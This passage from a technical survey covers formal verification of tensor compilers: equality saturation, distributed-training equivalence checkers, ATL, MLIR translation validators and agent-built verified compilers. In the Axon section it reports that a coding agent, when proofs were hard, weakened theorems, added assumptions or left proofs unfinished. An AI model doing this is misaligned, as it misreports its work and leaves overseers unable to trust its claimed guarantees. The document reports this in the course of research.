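A kernel can split the long sum behind each entry of a matrix product into equal groups and add the partial sums at the end. The axiom holds for any number of groups, so Prism can verify a kernel once and then try different group sizes to find the fastest. On common components of language models, its kernels ran up to 4.9 times faster than those from ordinary compilers.

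Prism's axioms are incomplete. For example, Prism can't use them to prove that T + T equals 2T, so it may reject a correct kernel. This can make the final program slower, but not incorrect. A false axiom would be worse, because Prism could accept a wrong kernel. Wu and colleagues have no formal proof that their roughly 70 axioms are sound, but they reviewed the axioms by hand, and every generated kernel passed their random tests.

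EquiForge, which Zhan and colleagues presented in September 2026, puts graph rewrites and low-level kernel design in one e-graph. It derives fused kernels similar to the handwritten FlashAttention kernel from the plain formula for attention. Its 120 rules assume real-number arithmetic. Zhan and colleagues use algebra software to check the identities behind one type of fusion, and compare the finished kernels' outputs with PyTorch's, allowing a relative error of 1%. This tolerance is wide enough to hide bugs. For example, in the 30-column softmax with unmasked padding, the two extra columns increase the denominator by less than 0.07% if the largest score in each row is 8.

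### How one false rule spreads

Equality saturation only adds forms that are meant to be equal to the original, so its safety depends on the rewrites that produce them. Yang and colleagues state that the extracted program is equivalent to the original if the rewrites are sound.

Suppose someone enters the padding rule from the last section without its precondition, as pad(pad(Y, l₁), l₂) → pad(Y, l₁ + l₂). The program computes Y − pad(pad(Y, −1), 1), which keeps the first entry of a vector and sets the rest to zero. For Y = [7, 8], the correct result is [7, 8] − [0, 8] = [7, 0].

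1. The false rule merges the class of pad(pad(Y, −1), 1) with the class of pad(Y, 0).
2. A true rule, pad(Y, 0) → Y, merges both with the class of Y.
3. The subtraction now has the same class for both inputs, so another true rule, x − x → 0, adds a constant zero to the class of the result.
4. Extraction picks the zero because it costs nothing to compute, and the program returns [0, 0].

An ordinary compiler would have made a mistake only where it applied the false rule, but in the e-graph the mistake affects every operation that uses Y. If another part of the program computes the sum of Y, the e-graph treats that sum as equal to the sum of [0, 8]. Extraction can make things worse, because it searches for the most efficient program and a false equality often makes a program look more efficient.

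Two steps that are each correct in their own kind of arithmetic can also contradict each other. Regrouping a sum is correct over the real numbers, and computing constants in advance is correct in floats if the compiler rounds as the chip does. An optimiser that does both can reduce (10^8 + 1) − 10^8 to 0 by rounding and to 1 by regrouping. This merges the classes of 0 and 1, so the rules x × 1 → x and x × 0 → 0 make any x that the program multiplies by 1 equal to 0.

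Willsey and colleagues show how to make an e-graph stop with an error if two different constants end up in the same class. This check would catch the second example but not the first, because Y is an input whose value is unknown during optimisation. Their library also supports rules with conditions, such as x / x → 1 only if x ≠ 0.

*Rewrite Rule Inference Using Equality Saturation* (Nandi, Willsey and colleagues, 2021) warns that rules may be subtly incorrect and that developers must recheck them whenever the meaning of the language changes. Even the rule (x × y) / z → x × (y / z), from the opening example, fails for whole-number division, where (3 × 1) / 2 rounds down to 1 but 3 × (1 / 2) is 0.

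An engine bug that merges the wrong two classes does the same damage as a false rule. Engines are hard to verify, partly because the techniques that make them fast also make them complicated. In *Semantic foundations of equality saturation*, Suciu, Wang and Zhang (2025) write that the method's theory lags behind its practice.

### Replaying the chain of rewrites

One way to avoid trusting the engine is to make it justify its results. Flatt, Coward and colleagues (2022), in *Small Proofs from Congruence Closure*, added this feature to egg. Whenever the engine connects two e-nodes, it records the reason, which is either a rule or the equality of their inputs. To justify a result, it follows these records from the original expression to the final one and outputs the rewrites in order. With the rules a + 0 = a and 2 + 2 = 4, for example, it can produce this chain:

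f(a + 0, g(a + 0, 2 + 2))
→ f(a, g(a + 0, 2 + 2))
→ f(a, g(a + 0, 4))
→ f(a, g(a, 4))

In this form of translation validation, a checker applies each rule at the stated place and confirms that the result matches the next line. The checker doesn't need an e-graph, so it can be much smaller than the engine. If a bug in the engine produces a wrong result, the check fails at some step.

The checker still has to trust the rules. In the padding example, the chain is

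Y − pad(pad(Y, −1), 1) → Y − pad(Y, 0) → Y − Y → 0.

A checker with the same false rule accepts it. A checker that knows the precondition l₁ ≥ 0 rejects the first step.

Researchers at Intel went further when they used egg to optimise circuit designs. A commercial verification tool proved that each step in the chain produced an equivalent circuit, so they didn't have to trust the rewrite rules either. The tool can fail if it compares the first and last circuits directly, because they differ too much. In one case, the optimisation took less than a minute but checking the chain took 4.7 hours. Flatt and colleagues shortened the proofs, which cut the checking time to 2.3 hours. Finding the shortest proof is intractable in general, so they use a fast approximate method whose proofs are on average 72.8% as long as those from Z3.

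### Rules that include their proofs

The rules must also be true. *SuperTensor-lean* makes the proof one of four fields in a rule's record, alongside the left side, the right side and a name, so Lean can't create a rule without a proof. Nobody could add the padding rule without its precondition, because that version of the rule has no proof. The engine is outside the trusted computing base because a separate validation step checks its result, using 21 theorems about replacing equals with equals.

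The proofs apply to tensors over any commutative ring, a number system where addition, subtraction and multiplication follow the usual laws. Integers that wrap around at 8 bits are one example, so the rules hold even when tensor entries overflow. TensorRight doesn't cover this case because its integers are unbounded. The proofs don't apply to floats, which break the ring laws. Those laws also don't define a maximum or exponential, so a proof about ReLU or softmax would need further definitions. Three parts of the project's extraction code have passed hundreds of tests but still lack complete proofs.

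LambdaClass' *OptiSat* verifies the engine itself. Its Lean proofs cover matching, merging, restoring consistency and extraction for any language whose meaning the user defines. Users must trust their own definitions and Lean's proof checker. The proofs don't cover the engine's parallel versions or those with time and size limits, which a compiler would probably want for large models.

### What extraction leaves outside the proof

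If every equality in an e-graph is true, any extracted selection that provides an e-node for every class it needs and contains no cycle is equivalent to the original program. A poor cost model can make the extracted program slower but not incorrect. OptiSat can therefore pass the integer program to an outside solver and check the answer.

But a cap on the number of operations in the source program still may not hold for the code that runs. Rewriting AB + AC as A(B + C) halves the number of operations, but other rewrites increase it. For one attention workload, EquiForge chose a kernel in which two groups of threads compute the same scores, because duplicating the work let more of the GPU run in parallel.

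Extraction also determines how the results are rounded. An e-graph built on real arithmetic treats AB + AC and A(B + C) as equivalent, and a cost model based on running times selects the faster one. Since those times differ between GPUs, the same source and proved rules can produce different graphs on two machines, with results that differ in their last digits.

Finally, other software has to translate the program into the e-graph's language and turn the extracted result into code. According to *eqsat* (2025), most work on code optimisation runs equality saturation in an external library. *eqsat* instead builds e-graphs into the compiler's intermediate representation, which avoids the move to a separate library. SuperTensor-lean generates C, Rust or CUDA from the extracted graph. For the preceding lowering step, the project cites the theorem `lower_kernelCount_eq_opCount`. Judging by its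 name, the theorem shows that the number of kernels equals the number of operations, which would be much weaker than semantic preservation in Leroy's sense.

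## Checking that a distributed model matches its single-device original

The optimisers described so far rewrite a graph that runs on one chip, but a frontier model runs on thousands. Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs, and DeepSeek used about 2,000 for its V3 model, according to the slides for *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025). Developers usually write such a model as if it would run on a single device with unlimited memory. An engineer or a framework then divides the work and adds operations that move data between chips, so an inspector who approved the original graph has not seen the added operations.

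### Splitting a model across devices

Large training runs usually combine three ways of dividing the work:

- Data parallelism gives every device a copy of the model and a different share of the training examples, and the devices then add up their gradients (the numbers that determine how training adjusts the weights).
- Tensor parallelism splits individual operations, such as a large matrix product, across several devices.
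- Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different devices, which pass small batches of data from one to the next.

Devices combine their results through collective operations. An all-reduce adds up one tensor from each device and gives every device the total. An all-gather joins the tensors instead of adding them.

To multiply the row X = [1 2] by the column W = [3; 4], a single device computes 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. With tensor parallelism, device 0 holds 1 and 3 and computes 1 × 3 = 3, while device 1 holds 2 and 4 and computes 2 × 4 = 8. An all-reduce then adds these results and gives both devices 11. The table shows what happens if the engineer gets this step wrong.

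| Communication step | Device 0 | Device 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One all-reduce (correct) | 11 | 11 |
| No all-reduce | 3 | 8 |
| Two all-reduces | 22 | 22 |
| All-gather instead | [3 8] | [3 8] |

The all-gather changes the tensor's shape, so a simple check may catch an error in its use. A missing or repeated all-reduce leaves the shape unchanged, and the program keeps running with wrong values. An all-reduce can also include the wrong devices. Suppose two more devices apply the same W to another example, [5 6], and should get 39. If the all-reduce sums across all four devices, each gets 50, which mixes two unrelated examples.

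These mistakes are common. Lu and colleagues found 79 bugs of this general kind in the records of three training systems: 26 in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler. About two thirds involved splitting an operation incorrectly, and a third involved communication. One error in how Megatron-LM scaled its training loss took developers and users months of discussion to pinpoint.

Comparing numerical results is a weak way to find bugs in a distributed model, because splitting a sum changes its rounding and nobody can run a full-size frontier model on one device to get a reference result. Developers therefore often rely on indirect evidence. *AdNanny* (2026) describes a language model for advertising tasks. To check whether their Megatron-based trainer matched the reference implementation of DeepSeek's model, its developers aligned the settings of each operation and compared scores on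 three benchmarks. The scores differed by less than one percentage point (90.49% and 90.37% on school mathematics, for example), and the training loss fell steadily. But an error that changes few answers would pass this test, and the loss can keep falling even if one layer's gradients are wrong.

### TrainVerify

TrainVerify, by Lu and colleagues, instead tries to prove that the two versions agree. It takes two execution plans from nnScaler, a framework that splits models automatically. One is for a single GPU and the other is for the whole cluster. Both are graphs of a complete training step, including the gradients and the metrics. TrainVerify also needs the "lineage" of the tensors, a record of which pieces in the cluster's plan correspond to each tensor in the original.

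Let t be a tensor in the original graph and t₁, …, tₙ its pieces. For every input x, TrainVerify has to prove

t(x) = t₁(x) ⊕ … ⊕ tₙ(x),

where the lineage determines the meaning of ⊕. The pieces may be identical copies of t, they may add up to t, or they may form t when joined together. In the example, the two products must add up to the original result before the all-reduce, and each must equal it afterwards. TrainVerify replaces the four inputs with unknown real numbers x₁, x₂, w₁ and w₂ and passes the conditions to Z3. If the all-reduce is missing, one condition becomes x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ = x₁w₁, and the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 are a counterexample.

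A whole model is far too large for one query, so TrainVerify cuts both graphs into stages at the tensors with known lineage. The proof for each stage assumes that its inputs match, which the proofs for earlier stages must establish. TrainVerify can check the stages in parallel, and it accepts the plan only if every check succeeds.

A single stage may still contain millions of numbers, so TrainVerify also shrinks the tensors. A matrix product that sums thousands of terms becomes one that sums two. It can't sum only one, because then there would be no addition left to check. Lu and colleagues justify this by noting that most tensor operations apply the same formula at every output position i and choose their inputs by an affine rule:

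input position = M·i + b.

The output at position 0 determines b, and the change in output after one step along each axis determines the columns of M. Two programs that agree for all inputs at positions with indices 0 or 1 must therefore agree everywhere. For sums, induction extends agreement from two terms to any number. TrainVerify keeps the axes and limits their sizes, while TensorRight leaves the sizes unknown and limits how many axes it has to check.

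This argument is an ordinary written proof, and it applies only to operations that fit the pattern. Embedding lookups and top-k don't fit it, so they need special treatment. An index that wraps around after position 127, as in XLA's faulty scatter rewrite, isn't affine either, and a shrunken tensor would be too small to reach that position.

TrainVerify took eight hours to verify a plan for training Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs, and nine hours for DeepSeek-V3 671B on 2,048. It ran on a server with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory. Lu and colleagues also reproduced 14 known bugs from the three training systems, and TrainVerify detected each within a minute. It also found a new bug in nnScaler's example code. nnScaler could split a text between devices without splitting the table of word positions to match, so a device holding the second half treated it as the beginning of the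 text.

Some distributed plans differ from the original on purpose. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. To reduce communication, its distributed version limits how many machines a token's experts can be on. Because this makes the two versions not equivalent, TrainVerify lets the user replace the approximate step with the exact one before checking. The resulting proof applies to a plan without the limit, which differs slightly from the plan that runs.

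### Scalify and Entangle

Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider SMT solvers unnecessarily heavy for this task because large parts of the two graphs have the same structure. Their *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* presents Scalify, which uses equality saturation instead. Scalify takes the graphs that Amazon's software generates for one core and for many on its Trainium chips, and tests whether their outputs end up in the same e-class, as Prism does with kernels.

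Ordinary rewrite rules are not enough, because a piece of a tensor isn't equal to the whole. Scalify therefore also records how the tensors in the two graphs are related. It checks the two-device product as follows.

1. Annotations logged by the compiler show that X and W are "sharded", or split, along the axis that the product sums over.
2. A rule concludes that the local products, 3 and 8, are "partial" results, which still have to be added up.
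3. Another rule recognises that an all-reduce adds them up, so each device now holds the full result.

Suppose the all-reduce is missing and the next operation adds 10. The devices compute 13 and 18, which add up to 31, whereas the original program returns 21. No rule allows adding 10 here, so Scalify can't match that operation to the original and reports the line of source code it came from.

Scalify also has to detect tensors that have the right shape but hold their entries in the wrong order. One such bug in Amazon's software came from a reshape that should have included a transposition. Scalify gives each axis a symbol, follows the symbols through both graphs, and looks for a reordering that makes them match.

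Because Scalify treats each tensor as a whole, tensor size and the number of devices have little effect on its running time. It also reuses its results for layers with the same structure. It verified Llama 3.1 405B in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on a six-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Zulkifli and colleagues write that TrainVerify takes days on this model, but Lu and colleagues measured eight hours. The tasks were also very different, since TrainVerify checked a full training step on 8,192 GPUs and Scalify checked only inference on 32 cores. Scalify doesn't yet support pipeline parallelism.

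Entangle, from researchers at New York University and ByteDance, also uses e-graphs but proves a weaker relation, which Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) call model refinement in *It Takes Two to Entangle*. Refinement holds if one can reconstruct the original model's outputs from the distributed ones just by rearranging entries and adding tensors. This suits programs that deliberately leave their results in pieces, but refinement can also hold when a necessary all-reduce is missing. If the two-device program ends with 3 on one device and 8 on the other, their sum is 11, so refinement holds even if the engineer meant both devices to have 11.

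Users can therefore also tell Entangle which relation they expect. Wang and colleagues reproduced nine real bugs, and detecting three of them required this. In all three, the program failed to combine values from different devices. Another bug came from ByteDance's training code, which used tensor parallelism on T devices. The code added up T copies of an auxiliary loss without first dividing the loss by T, so the result was T times too large.

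### Comparing two frameworks

Companies often serve a model with different software from the library its developers published it in. The two programs may use different operations, store the same weights in different layouts and call different fused kernels. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares Hugging Face's Transformers library with vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. Writing rules by hand for every such difference would be impractical, so the paper's tool, Emerge, works out the rules as it runs.

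Emerge runs both programs on the same input and looks for intermediate tensors whose values match within a tolerance of 10^−2. Each match suggests that two parts of the graphs compute the same thing, so Emerge forms a general rule that would explain it and tries to validate the rule. In GPT-2, for example, one program splits a tensor into pieces of width 512 and the other splits it into three equal pieces. The two operations agree only if the tensor is 3 × 512 entries wide, so Emerge adds this precondition and proves the rule with Z3. It then merges the two e-classes and recomputes the later operations from a single shared value, which keeps rounding differences from building up.

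Across five models, Emerge used 86 instances of such rules, of which Z3 proved 64. The other 22 mostly involved fused kernels whose definitions the solver couldn't read, so Emerge only tested them on random inputs. Zhan and colleagues saw no wrong result from a tested rule, but they acknowledge that such a rule could make two different programs appear equivalent.

Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs. Two of the three it missed were in branches that the chosen inputs never triggered. Emerge also found eight previously unknown bugs. One was in vLLM, whose implementation of the first-generation Qwen models lacked a correction to attention that the models need for long texts.

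| | TrainVerify | Scalify | Entangle | Emerge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs compared | One-GPU and cluster plans for a training step | One-core and multi-core inference | One-GPU and multi-GPU graphs, mostly without gradients | Inference in two frameworks |
| Largest model | DeepSeek-V3 671B | Llama 3.1 405B | Up to eight layers of GPT or Llama 3 | Mistral 12B |
| Running time | 12 minutes to 9 hours | 48 seconds to 3 minutes | Up to about 4 minutes | 11 seconds to 6 minutes |
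| Known bugs detected | 14 of 14 | 17 of 19 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 13 |
| New bugs | 3 types | 5 | 1 | 8 |

Each team chose its own bugs, so the detection rates are not comparable. The rates also don't measure what share of all errors in distributed programs the tools would catch.

### What the checkers trust

All four tools perform translation validation, so a new way of splitting the model needs a new check.

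Equivalence checkers also treat the original graph as correct, which isn't always safe. Emerge found that the Transformers library ignored a GPT-2 setting for scaling attention scores when it used certain fast kernels. vLLM had the same fault. If both graphs leave out the scaling, an equivalence checker won't detect the error. TrainVerify has a related weakness because nnScaler produces both of the plans that TrainVerify compares. If nnScaler misinterprets the Python program, the error could appear in both.

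An error in TrainVerify's definitions of the operations could make it accept a faulty plan. Lu and colleagues rewrote 40 operations by hand in a form that Z3 can use, which took 500 lines of code and 32 hours. They also had to reconstruct the calculation of the gradient's overall size, because nnScaler keeps that code outside the graph.

Scalify and Entangle depend more on their rules. Scalify's 25 general rules and its support for individual operations take up about 6,500 lines of code. Entangle has 4,100 lines of rules and checks on when they apply, some adapted from TASO and TENSAT. Both teams describe their tools as sound, meaning that the tools never accept a wrong graph, but this holds only if every rule is true.

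Fused kernels are the hardest part to check at this level. A user of Entangle has to supply a rule describing what each unfamiliar kernel computes, and Entangle assumes the rule is correct. Emerge runs the kernels on random inputs. These tests are reasonable evidence against ordinary mistakes, but they would almost certainly miss a kernel that someone had deliberately made to misbehave only on a rare input.

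### From matching graphs to running code

A distributed program can be correctly proved equivalent to the original and still perform operations that the inspector never approved, because all four relations concern values in the original graph. A plan that computed every tensor correctly and also copied the weights to another machine could satisfy TrainVerify's definition. An inspector who wants to know where a program sends its results therefore has to check the communication operations separately.

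The proof also covers only the graph of nnScaler's plan, not the Python code that nnScaler generates from it for each GPU. Lu and colleagues found that some plans contained gradient tensors that later operations used but no operation produced. The generated code still worked because PyTorch calculates gradients in its own way. However, a fault in the code generator could also produce incorrect code from a correct plan, and TrainVerify would not detect it.

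The graph represents an all-reduce as a sum over devices, but on the cluster a communication library has to carry it out with the right buffers and at the right time. Lu and colleagues' proofs exclude these libraries, the GPU kernels, and errors such as updating only some of the stored gradients. Zulkifli and colleagues note that devices in a pipeline can read data before it is ready, even if the graph is correct. TrainVerify also uses real-number arithmetic, so its proofs don't cover rounding.

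A compiler still has to fuse each device's operations and lower them to machine code. Most of the defects that Google's automated searches found in XLA were in these later steps. If a faulty kernel computes the wrong partial products, the result can be wrong even when the all-reduce that adds them is correct.

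## Compiling tensor programs to loops with proofs

After a framework divides a model between devices, a compiler turns each device's operations into loops that read and write memory. Researchers have built compilers with a proof that the translation into loops is correct, but so far they target CPUs. Their methods come largely from CompCert, a verified C compiler.

### CompCert and the edges of its proof

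CompCert translates C into assembly through a series of intermediate representations, each with its own formal semantics. Every pass has a proof by simulation. The proof defines when a state of the original program matches a state of the translated one, for example because corresponding variables hold equal values. It then shows that the two programs start in matching states and stay matched as they run. The proofs for successive passes combine into one theorem, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, write as

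for all p, a and ξ: compile(p) = OK(a) ⟹ BackwardSim(C_ξ(p), A_ξ(a)).

Here p is a C program, a is the assembly program that CompCert produces from it, and ξ describes the external functions that both call. C_ξ(p) and A_ξ(a) are the formal executions of the two programs. Backward simulation implies semantic preservation in Leroy's sense. If the C program does something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, the theorem does not restrict what the assembly does from that point on.

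The theorem covers compilation from a C program that other software has already parsed and type-checked to a data structure that lists assembly instructions. It therefore excludes the preprocessor, the program that prints the assembly as text, the assembler and the linker. It also doesn't apply to C programs that CompCert rejects. Within these limits, the register allocator, which decides which values to keep in the processor's registers, is unverified, but a verified validator checks each of its results.

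*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes tests of CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, a fuzzer that generates random C programs. Every compiler tested produced wrong code for some valid program. In CompCert, the wrong code came from the front end, which had no proof at the time. After the developers repaired the front end, about six CPU-years of testing found no further wrong code. Csmith also led CompCert to produce a PowerPC instruction with an offset too large for its 16-bit field. The assembler rejected the code, but the proof was still valid because CompCert's formal model of the instruction lacked this size limit.

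### Scheduling as a series of proved rewrites

ATL, a small language for tensor programs developed mainly at MIT, applies the same approach to array code. *A Verified Approach to High-Performance Tensor-Program Optimization* (Liu, 2026) brings together ATL's three main stages: scheduling rewrites from 2022, a verified translation into loops from 2024, and verified sparse formats from 2026.

A tensor program specifies which values to compute, but not in what order or where to store them. These choices, called a schedule, can greatly affect speed. In Halide, a widely used language for image processing, engineers write the schedule as separate commands, such as one that splits a loop into blocks of eight. The compiler applies these commands as it lowers the program, and the intermediate results are hard to inspect or reason about because they often can't be written in Halide's source language.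 In ATL, each scheduling step replaces one ATL program with another, using a theorem in Rocq that the two are equal.

Liu illustrates this with a program that adds each entry of a vector f to the one before it. In simplified notation:

```
let buf = [ f[j]  for j < n ] in
[ (0 ≤ i−1) · buf[i−1] + buf[i]  for i < n ]
```

The condition in brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, so the first output is f[0]. As written, the program fills a buffer of n numbers before it computes any output. An engineer may prefer a program that works in blocks of eight, with a buffer small enough to stay in fast memory.

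Liu's proof script makes this change with ten commands. It first replaces each read of buf with the matching entry of f. It then applies a theorem about any vector x of length n:

x = truncate(flatten(tile(x, 8)), n).

The right side cuts x into rows of eight, joins the rows again and removes any extra entries at the end. The remaining commands simplify the result, which is another ATL program:

```
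truncate(flatten(
  [ let v = [ (8b+k < n) · ((0 ≤ 8b+k−1) · f[8b+k−1] + f[8b+k])  for k < 8 ] in
    [ (8b+k < n) · v[k]  for k < 8 ]
  for b < ⌈n/8⌉ ]), n)
```

ATL's compiler lowers this to C code of roughly the following form:

```
for (int b = 0; b < (n + 7) / 8; b++) {
  float v[8] = {0};
  for (int k = 0; k < 8; k++)
    if (8*b + k < n)
      v[k] = (8*b + k >= 1 ? f[8*b + k - 1] : 0) + f[8*b + k];
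  for (int k = 0; k < 8; k++)
    if (8*b + k < n)
      output[8*b + k] = v[k];
}
```

If f contains the numbers 1 to 10, all three versions return 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19. The second block covers positions 8 to 15, but the condition 8b + k < n stops it from writing past position 9. This condition serves the same purpose as the mask missing from the 30-column softmax.

Flatten and truncate are examples of what Liu calls reshape operators, which control where a program stores its results. Without them, rearranging the loops would also rearrange the output. Suppose a program computes a 4 × 4 matrix product in 2 × 2 blocks. The entry in row 1, column 0 (counting from zero) belongs at position 4 in memory. But if the program stores entries in the order it computes them, this entry goes to position 2, because the program finishes the first block before starting the next. It would compute every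 value correctly but store many of them in the wrong place.

### The lowering theorem and the bug it exposed

Let ⟦e⟧ be the tensor that an ATL program e denotes. A scheduling rewrite from e to e′ comes with a proof that ⟦e⟧ = ⟦e′⟧. To carry this guarantee over to the C code, one also needs a theorem about lowering, which Liu, Bernstein and colleagues (2024), in *A Verified Compiler for a Functional Tensor Language*, were the first to prove for a language of this kind. In outline, it states that

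if e′ is well typed and memory m holds its inputs, then ⟨lower(e′), m⟩ ⇓ m′ and m′[output] = ⟦e′⟧.

The loops for a well-typed program finish with the correct tensor in the output buffer. Since ⟦e⟧ = ⟦e′⟧, this is also the tensor the program denoted before scheduling.

Much of the difficulty was in proving that reshape operators send each value to the right place in memory. Attempting the proof exposed a soundness bug in how the lowering algorithm published in 2022 handled truncation. Reshape operators normally add no instructions. In the C code above, flatten appears only as the index 8*b + k, and truncate doesn't appear at all, which is safe because the condition already prevents writes beyond position n − 1.

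Suppose a variant of the example computes 16 real values and then truncates them to 10, with no condition on the writes. The ATL program is valid and denotes the first 10 values. If the compiler leaves out the truncation, the loops write all 16. If the vector is one row of a matrix, the last six values end up in the next row.

Liu and colleagues repaired the algorithm with a type system that makes such safety conditions explicit. Its types record which entries of a tensor are padding, so the compiler can tell whether a truncation removes only padding or removes real data. The theorem holds only for programs that pass this check. As with CompCert, the fault was in a part of the compiler that had no proof yet.

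ATL's theorems establish equality only over the real numbers, whereas the C code uses floats. ATL's semantics define an out-of-bounds tensor read as zero. C has no such rule, so a separate check has to show that the scheduled program never reads out of bounds.

### Sparse tensors and speed

The latest extension deals with tensors that consist mostly of zeros. Programs often store only the non-zero entries and their positions. The row [0, 0, 5, 0] then becomes the value 5 and the position 2, and multiplying it by the column [1, 2, 3, 4] takes one multiplication instead of four. In *A Mechanized Algebra of Verified Data Structures for Optimizing Sparse Tensor Programs*, Liu, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) prove that compressing a tensor and then decompressing it returns the original:

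decompress(compress(x)) = x.

An engineer can insert this pair anywhere in a program and then simplify until the loops visit only the stored entries. The proof works for combinations of formats, because Liu and colleagues define a format separately for each axis and list the properties it must have. But the result is again an equality over the reals. In floating-point arithmetic, zero times infinity is NaN, so skipping a zero can change the answer.

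Verified tensor code can be fast. Liu and colleagues describe the performance of ATL's dense programs as comparable to Halide's. However, ATL produces C, and its theorem doesn't cover the compiler that turns the C into machine code. Using CompCert, a verified compiler, for this step would usually produce slower code than using GCC, a standard unverified one. In measurements by Wang and colleagues, 29 small programs took about 20% less time when compiled by GCC than by CompCert, and six larger ones took between 1% and 54% less.

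### Checking each compilation in MLIR

ATL's developers designed the language with proof in mind. Production tensor compilers already exist, and they change too quickly for anyone to keep a proof of the whole compiler up to date. Many use MLIR, the LLVM project's open-source framework for building compilers. MLIR provides several intermediate languages, called dialects, for whole-tensor operations, loops and lower-level code. TensorFlow and the compiler IREE use MLIR.

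*SMT-Based Translation Validation for Machine Learning Compiler* (Bang, Nam and colleagues, 2022) presents the first SMT-based translation validator for MLIR. The validator needs no hints about what the compiler did. It covers the lowering of tensor operations to loops, the assignment of tensors to memory buffers, and simple loop optimisations, but not optimisations for particular chips.

SMT solvers are slow at floating-point arithmetic, and many compilation steps don't depend on its details. Moving a tensor into a buffer, for example, should preserve its values whatever they are. Bang and colleagues therefore replace addition with an unknown function and give the solver only a few properties of addition, such as a + b = b + a. If two programs agree for every function with these properties, they also agree for actual floating-point addition.

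This also reduces the number of bits needed to represent each number. Suppose a compiler changes a + b to b + a. The two programs share their two inputs and each produces one result, so at most four different numbers can occur, and two bits are enough to represent each one instead of 32. If the solver finds a difference between the programs, it may be a false alarm caused by the simplification, so the tool adds detail and tries again.

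Bang and colleagues validated high-level transformations for three models, SqueezeNet, MobileNet and a text classifier, but had to split the models into parts. They also ran their tool on hundreds of MLIR's own tests. MLIR had no official formal semantics, so they derived one from its documentation, which in several places was ambiguous or disagreed with the implementation.

*HEC* (Yin, Song and colleagues, 2025) focuses on larger changes to loops. It puts both versions of a program in an e-graph and applies 62 fixed rules for arithmetic and logic. Fixed rules are not enough for loop transformations, because the number of copied instructions varies. If a compiler unrolls a loop of 101 steps by a factor of two, the new program has 50 double steps and one single step. HEC looks for pairs of loops that fit such a pattern, uses Z3 to check that the bounds match, and creates a rule for that pair.

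Most of HEC's checks on single transformations took less than a minute. Checks on nested unrolling, which copies a loop body many times, often took several minutes. In a separate test of arithmetic rewrites, HEC took 38 minutes for its largest case, which had 108,012 lines of code.

HEC also found two kinds of error in mlir-opt, MLIR's standard optimisation tool. One came from unrolling loops that should not run at all. For n = 5, a loop from n + 10 to 2n starts at 15 and ends at 10, so its body should never run, but after unrolling it ran once. The other came from fusing two loops. In the original program, the first loop copies each entry of an array to the next position, and the second then adds 1 to every entry except the first. Starting from [5, 0, 0, 0], the correct result is [5, 6, 6, 6]. The fused loop adds 1 to each entry before copying it onward, and returns [5, 6, 7, 8].

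Like Scalify and Entangle, HEC is sound only if its rules are correct, including its loop patterns. Z3 checks whether two loops meet a pattern's conditions, but it does not check whether the pattern itself is correct.

*Practical Formal Verification for MLIR Programs* (Tucker, Pouchet and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent of these validators, which depends less on how the compiler rearranged the program. The validator accepts only certain kinds of program and interprets both versions with a mixture of concrete values and symbols. The paper applies it to hundreds of program variants from mlir-opt and two AMD toolchains, MLIR-AIR and MLIR-AIE.

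Proving two programs equal takes time proportional to the number of operations they execute, so the time depends on tensor size as well as code length. The 128 × 64 by 64 × 30 matrix product from the softmax example requires about 490,000 additions and multiplications. A product of two 1024 × 1024 matrices requires more than two billion, so the same check would take over 4,000 times as long.

### Axon's proofs and their foundations

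Validators are popular partly because proving a whole compiler used to take years. Wang and colleagues estimate that the first verified version of CompCert took about three person-years over five years. In 2026, two projects used coding agents to cut this time to weeks.

The Axon compiler is the smaller of the two. Of the 38,188 lines of Lean that Claude Code wrote for Rinard, 30,997 state and prove theorems. The agent spent the vast majority of its running time searching for proofs, and it sometimes got stuck on theorems that were false. When a proof was difficult, it often tried to weaken the theorem, add assumptions or leave part of the proof unfinished. Lean can check that a proof is complete, but a person still has to read the theorem to confirm it is the intended one.

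Axon needs fewer proofs because its optimisations produce certificates instead. For example, an optimisation may replace y = x + 1 with y = 4 because x always equals 3 at that point. The certificate records that x equals 3 there, lists which values must agree in the old and new programs, and matches each step of the new program to steps of the old one. Axon's verified checker tests 31 conditions on each certificate. The checker has about 1,000 lines of code and more than 4,500 lines of proof, but an agent can add a new optimisation without writing another proof.

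Rinard's approach slows compilation. Axon took 103 seconds to compile one benchmark with optimisations, while GNU Fortran took 0.14 seconds. Axon's compiled programs also ran 2.18 times slower on average than GNU Fortran's.

Rinard writes that the proofs removed any need to examine the verified code. Levine (2026), in *Paper*, a comp.compilers newsgroup post, called the claim that AI-written proofs make testing unnecessary "a wee bit aggressive". Rinard did test Axon throughout its development, but he only scanned the unverified parts, including the language definition and the model of the ARM processor, and judged them broadly plausible.

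In later tests described in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, agents ran 8,200 random instruction sequences both in Axon's formal ARM model and on a real chip. Of these sequences, 82% exposed a defect in the model or in the code that prints the assembly. For several instructions, this code always printed the same register, regardless of which one the program specified.

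The most serious defect was that the model compared floats by treating their bits as signed integers. This reverses the order of negative numbers, so −2 counted as greater than −1. Axon's correctness proofs relied on this model, so for programs that compare negative floats, they applied to a machine that behaves differently from the real chip.

Five repairs by agents, costing $19.19 in total, fixed everything the tests had found. The comparison bug also required changes to the proofs. The 82% figure doesn't measure how often Axon miscompiles programs, because the sequences were random and not the compiler's output.

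### A six-week port of CompCert

CompCert4Lean is a much larger project, in which one author directed coding agents to move the verified core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The agents used at least 83.5 billion tokens, mostly to reread context. The author sent them 1,071 messages, only three of which gave technical direction. Most of the others assigned work, scheduled reviews or told the agents to continue.

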